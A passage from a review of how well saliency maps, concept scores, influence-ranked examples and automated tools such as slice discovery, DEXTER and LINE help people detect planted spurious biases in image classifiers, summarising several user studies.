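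More recent user studies still compare maps with other maps. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people to identify which object in a photograph a map referred to, from either a corrected or an uncorrected map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate maps from three differently trained networks.

The 84.1% for Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves and the 80.8% for the grid on Peeky and Stretchy don't show which display is better, because the tasks were different. The first figure is for predicting a classifier's output, and the second is for judging which attributes it uses. The pictures, the number of examples and the biases also differed.

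A fair experiment would need at least one bias away from the object, such as snow behind a dog, and one on the object itself, such as fur colour, because the first would favour saliency maps and the second would favour the grid. It should also include a group that sees a grid with a heatmap beside every picture, to test whether the maps add anything once people can compare 50 images at a glance.

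Summarising the maps by computer might be better than asking people to look at 50 of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful regions, such as sky or road, and tabulates how much the classifier relies on each kind across many images. In tests with planted biases, the tables revealed a shortcut even when it appeared in only a small fraction of the images. A ten-row grid would often miss such a rare attribute. But these were technical tests, so they don't show whether people would find more biases with the tables than with a grid.

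## Finding a bias that no one has named in advance

Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of five attributes to judge, which helped them because a question about colour prompts people to look at the colours. Someone checking a new X-ray classifier has no such list and may not think to check whether the hospital's tag in the corner of the image matters.

Biases are harder to find when no one has named them in advance. Im and colleagues asked people to describe two vehicle detectors, and most didn't mention the faulty one's mistakes. Snow behind a wolf is an unusually easy case, since many students noticed it without being shown any explanation.

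Finding a bias also depends on looking at a picture that contains it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe what a person has to do to find a spurious signal with each type of explanation. With a heatmap, they normally have to open the map of a picture that contains the signal, computed for the class the signal counts towards, and notice that the map marks it. With training images ranked by their influence on a prediction, they have to start from a picture that contains the signal and notice that the top-ranked images contain it too. With concept scores, they have to think of the signal themselves and collect pictures of it before computing the scores.

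Suppose a classifier relies on a tag that appears on 2% of X-rays. If someone opens the heatmaps for 50 random X-rays, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the X-rays has the tag. If the person then has a 50% chance of noticing the tag and a 50% chance of regarding it as a fault, the chance of finding the bias is the product of the three, 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 16%.

Recognising a fault requires knowledge of the subject. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that relied on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. A layperson might not see any difference between pictures from two scanners, let alone know that the difference has no medical meaning.

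### Quality testers for a dog classifier

In an earlier experiment, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the predicted labels and heatmaps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They were not asked about any particular attribute.

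One classifier was sound. Another had learned from pictures in which the researchers had replaced the backgrounds with scenes such as a waterfall, a canyon or snow, so that it relied on the background. A third had learned from wrong labels. These are the median ratings:

| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
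| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, mostly citing its predictions as the reason. They did the same with a classifier whose last layer the researchers had reset, and with one that had to label breeds it had never seen. Anyone who knows dogs can see without a heatmap that a beagle labelled "pug" is wrong. The researchers conclude that people relied mainly on the predicted labels, but note that this might not hold in domains participants know nothing about.

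That conclusion fits the background bias less well. For each type of heatmap, most participants said the biased classifier's map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. With two of the three types, the biased classifier's median rating was two points lower than the sound classifier's. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the biased classifier. Everyone saw heatmaps, so we don't know how people would have rated it from the pictures and predictions alone.

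The maps did contain evidence of the bias. In a separate computer test, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. For 15 heatmap methods, they compared the map of a whole picture with a reference based on the map of its background alone. The average similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. So at least part of the difficulty was in deciding not to sell the classifier after seeing a map that marks the background.

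### What changes when people know what to suspect

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested directly how much it helps to know about possible spurious signals. They recruited 200 people, including 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the field. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Everyone then used the same five-point scale, this time to rate how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for deployment.

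The researchers planted three signals in their training pictures: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on a signal, they added that signal to pictures the network had not assigned to the associated class. They counted the network as biased if more than 85% of those pictures switched to that class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals.

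Participants saw either predictions only or one of three kinds of explanation. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad. The concept scores came from TCAV, which needs a set of pictures showing a concept, such as floppy ears. TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate the network's activations for those pictures from its activations for others, and the weights of this classifier give a direction v. The sensitivity of a class score to the concept is then

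sensitivity = g·v,

where g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations. A positive value means that moving the activations towards the concept raises the score.

The remaining explanation showed training images ranked by influence, which is an estimate of how the error on a picture would change if one training image counted for slightly more. The formula is

influence = −g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(train),

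where each g is the gradient of the error on one picture with respect to the network's weights, and H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. Since such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, the researchers computed them on a linear model trained to imitate the network.

A simplified case shows how the choice of test picture can change which training image ranks first. If we leave out H and assume equal prediction errors, a linear model ranks training images of the same class by the dot product of their features with the test picture's. Suppose one training image shows a wolf in snow, with values of 2 for snow and 1 for muzzle, and another shows a wolf on grass, with values of 0 and 2. For a test wolf in snow with values of 2 and 1, the dot products are 5 and 2, so the snowy image ranks first. For a test wolf on grass with values of 0 and 1, they are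 1 and 2, so the snowy image ranks second.

The median ratings were:

| Display | Not told, sound | Not told, biased | Told, sound | Told, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images ranked by influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, the median rating with heatmaps and with concept scores was 4 for the sound classifier and 3 for the biased one. The researchers did not count this as a conclusive rejection. The middle of the scale is 3, and a median of 3 means that at least half the participants rated the biased classifier 3 or higher. Only the people who had been warned and saw concept scores gave it a median rating of 2, which means that at least half of them rated it below the middle of the scale.

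Calling the heatmaps and concept scores "ineffective" is still slightly harsh. Among people who had not been warned, ratings of the biased classifier differed significantly from the predictions-only condition for all three explanations. But a lower rating doesn't show that someone has found the planted signal, and a developer needs testers to identify the fault before fixing it.

One-point differences between these medians also deserve some caution. People who had been warned and saw only predictions gave the biased classifier a median rating of 4 and the sound one a 3, which is the wrong way round. They saw no explanation that could have misled them, so the difference may be noise.

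The ranked training images didn't help participants tell the biased classifier from the sound one. With the images, both classifiers received a rating of 3, though the biased one had received a 4 with predictions only. One possible reason is that the images looked reassuring. In the researchers' computer tests, the top-ranked training images belonged to the correct class more often for biased networks than for sound ones, and a person who sees a row of dogs of the right breed has little reason to suspect a bias.

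This is evidence against using influence-ranked examples to find an unnamed bias, and the heatmaps did a little better. We can't infer from it how a score-sorted grid would have done, because influence ranking starts from a single picture and doesn't contrast the two ends of the score range.

The two studies by the same team also use "reject" differently. In the 2020 study, a median rating of 2 with SmoothGrad did not count as a convincing rejection, partly because the ratings were so spread out, but in the 2022 study a median of 2 with concept scores did. By the 2022 standard, heatmaps had worked for the replaced backgrounds, perhaps because a whole background is easier to spot on a map than a small tag or a blur.

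### A heatmap can mark a tag the network ignores

Even when a person has thought of the right signal, a heatmap may not show whether the network uses it. Adebayo and colleagues made heatmaps for pictures with the tag, using both biased and unbiased networks, and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method would produce heatmaps that closely match the ideal map for the biased networks but not for the unbiased ones.

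| Heatmap method | Dogs, biased | Dogs, sound | Hand X-rays, biased | Hand X-rays, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

On dog photographs, the saliency maps resembled the ideal map almost as much when the network ignored the tag as when it relied on it. Maps from the plain gradient resembled it slightly more when the network ignored the tag. The methods did better on hand X-rays, but the difference in similarity between the two cases was never larger than 0.21. Someone who finds a highlighted tag should therefore remove it from the picture and see whether the score changes.

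The blurred background caused the opposite problem. The similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35, even though the researchers knew about the blur and used pictures that had it. A blur has no outline, and someone who saw a faint highlight over the background would probably not guess that sharpness was the reason.

The researchers also compared maps from biased and sound networks on pictures without the tag, to simulate a tester who doesn't know about it. They conclude that the maps would not have alerted anyone. The evidence for this is less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, around the level the researchers themselves describe as weak, so the maps evidently did differ. But a tester normally has no sound network to compare with, and two sound networks might also produce rather different maps.

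### Choosing between a fair and a biased face recogniser

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, did give people two models to compare. Their 40 participants looked at heatmaps from face-recognition networks, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in the cat-and-horse study. The fair network was trained on a balanced set of synthetic faces. One biased network was trained on a set that showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, and the other on a set that showed light-skinned faces only from the front.

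When participants compared the fair network with the one with only frontal dark-skinned faces, they chose the fair network 52.8% of the time, close to chance (P = 0.36). When they compared it with the network with only frontal light-skinned faces, they chose the biased network 58.1% of the time (P = 0.005). Their confidence did not indicate which network was fair.

The second result suggests that heatmaps can mislead people, but the evidence may be weaker than it looks. The P values are consistent with about 320 choices per pairing, or eight per person. In that case, 58.1% means that participants chose the biased network 186 times, 26 more than an even split. Rodrigues and colleagues used a binomial test, which treats every choice as independent. If some participants consistently preferred one style of map, their choices were not independent and the test overstates the evidence.

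This bias is also hard to reveal with any heatmap. The network's training data contained no side views of certain faces, and no region of a single face corresponds to that gap. A table of error rates by skin tone and pose would be more likely to reveal the bias, but only to someone who had thought to combine those two attributes.

### When the cue is missing from the picture

In principle, examples have one clear advantage over heatmaps, because a training image can contain a cue that is missing from the picture being explained, while a heatmap can mark only what is in that picture. For example, Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to use the square as a shortcut, so it often labelled sheep without one as cows.

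For one such sheep, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the animal. The map didn't reveal the red square because the test picture didn't have one. But the most influential training image was of a sheep with the square, and a heatmap computed over that image highlighted the square more than the animal.

The method has two steps. It first measures how similarly two pictures would change the network in training:

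similarity = (g(test)·g(train)) / (||g(test)|| × ||g(train)||),

where each g is again the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights. A value near 1 means that a small training step that reduces the error on one picture also reduces it on the other. The method then calculates how much this similarity would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, and displays the result as a heatmap on the training image.

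Bacha and George checked whether the marked pixels matter. They kept the top 10% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with an average value and trained the network for one more step. This reduced the error on the test picture by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. They did not test whether people find biases this way.

The advantage would often be smaller than it looks in the red square example. If every training sheep had the square, anyone who opened a few training images of sheep would have seen it without a ranking. A result from the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues may have the same problem. For pictures with a planted background, 91% of the most influential 1% of training images also had a planted background. If these were the birds and dogs from their main experiment, where every training picture had one of the two backgrounds, the figure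 is little evidence that the ranking can pick out a bias. Ranking should be more useful when only some of the training images contain the cue.

A score-sorted grid made only from held-out pictures would also have missed the square, since none of those pictures contained it. This is a good reason to make a second grid from the training images, even though a network's scores are less reliable for pictures it has already seen. The sheep end of that grid would be full of red squares, but the developer would still have to paste one onto a picture of a cow to find out whether the network uses the square.

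### Software that groups the failures

Software can suggest possible biases without anyone naming them first. One approach, slice discovery, looks for groups of similar images on which a model makes many mistakes. It needs the trained model and held-out images with correct labels. A person then looks at each group and describes what its images share.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether those descriptions are right. They used two slice discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, and a network that detects everyday objects. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 pictures, with a red border around every picture in which the network had missed the object. Some groups came from Domino, some came from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of mistakes. For each group, the students described where they thought the network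 did badly.

The researchers then found new pictures that matched each description and calculated

gap = accuracy on all pictures of the object − accuracy on the matching pictures.

They counted a description as correct if the gap was larger than 20 percentage points. 35% of the descriptions were correct for random mistakes, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes.

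These figures exclude 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers couldn't find at least 15 matching pictures for each. Some of those 44 may have described real faults that are hard to find and confirm because they are rare.

How well a description fitted its group did not predict whether it was correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for the two programs. This follows from how the programs choose pictures. Suppose a network detects 70% of all trains and also 70% of trains in snow. It would miss 30 out of 100 snowy trains, and a program that looks for similar mistakes might show 20 of those 30. "Snow" would fit all 20 pictures, but it would be incorrect because the network detects trains in snow as often as trains in general.

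People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one they all recognised as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. A team could collect these differing descriptions and test each one. Some participants wanted to test their own descriptions by calling up more pictures.

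This study comes closer than most to finding an unnamed problem, because participants wrote their own hypotheses and the researchers checked them against new pictures. But participants were looking for failures, and a classifier that relies on snow makes no mistakes to group if every wolf in the collection stands in snow and every husky on grass. Johnson and colleagues also compared the programs only with a random selection of mistakes, so we don't know whether either program would work better than a sorted grid or a set of heatmaps.

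### Software that writes the hypothesis

Other programs use language models to put the candidate bias into words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs only the trained classifier, with no photographs or labels. It starts with a phrase such as "a picture of a ___". A language model fills in the blank, an image generator makes a picture from the completed phrase, and the classifier scores the picture. The program then adjusts the language model's input to raise the score for the chosen class, and repeats these steps many times.

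The method worked well on a classifier trained to separate land birds from water birds on pictures in which most birds had a matching background. It produced the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. All eight words describe the setting rather than the bird, so anyone reading them would suspect the background without seeing the pictures.

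To produce a longer report, the program generates 50 images for a class, then has a language model caption them and describe the class and its possible biases. Carnemolla and colleagues tried this on classifiers that separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one on a set with too many men among the younger faces and too many women among the older ones, and another on a balanced set.

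In a user study, 100 online workers rated the reports from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.20 and 4.10 for the two classes of the biased classifier, and 3.89 and 3.88 for the balanced one. But the workers read in the question whether the classifier had a gender bias, and then rated whether the report identified this correctly, so the ratings don't show that a reader would have found the bias from the report alone.

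The published reports give some reason for doubt. The report on the biased classifier's younger class lists possible biases in skin tone and then facial features before it mentions a "slight focus" on men. The researchers had planted only the gender bias, though the others could also be real. A reader who didn't know which bias was planted would have to work out which suggestions to believe, and might well start with skin tone.

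A computer test suggests that most of the reported cues have some basis in the classifier. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, the researchers took the most prominent visual cue from the reports and added it to a plain request for a picture of that class. On average, the classifier assigned 81.1% of the pictures generated with the cue to the right class, up from 64.7% without it. The share rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. For rifles, adding people in dark clothing made the classifier less likely to answer "rifle", so that cue was probably wrong.

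*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes single units inside a network rather than whole classes. Its program needs to read a unit's value for any image but doesn't need the network's weights or gradients. It starts with 50 photographs for each of 1,000 ImageNet labels and records which labels give the unit high values. A language model then proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program records the unit's average value for those pictures. This repeats for ten rounds, after which the language model also tries to summarise the best concepts in a more general one.

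For one unit, the program started with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting", which gave a higher value than either. On average, about a quarter of the final descriptions were not in the starting list, so the search can find concepts that nobody supplied. The researchers also edited some photographs to remove the described object. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's value to nearly zero, although the editing did not always work cleanly.

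Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated the descriptions with automatic benchmarks and by comparing images. They did not have people look for biases. Someone would still have to find out which classes a unit affects and decide whether it should affect them, because a unit that responds to snow is harmless in a classifier of ski resorts but a fault in a classifier of wolves.

The starting list can also limit the search. One unit that contributed to a network's bathing cap class responded to graduation clothing, but the program didn't find this because the ImageNet labels it started from were unrelated to such clothing. The researchers also expect difficulties in medicine and satellite imaging, where language models and image generators may lack the relevant concepts. For example, a program that can't generate a realistic hand X-ray is unlikely to discover that a classifier relies on the tag in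 the image's corner.
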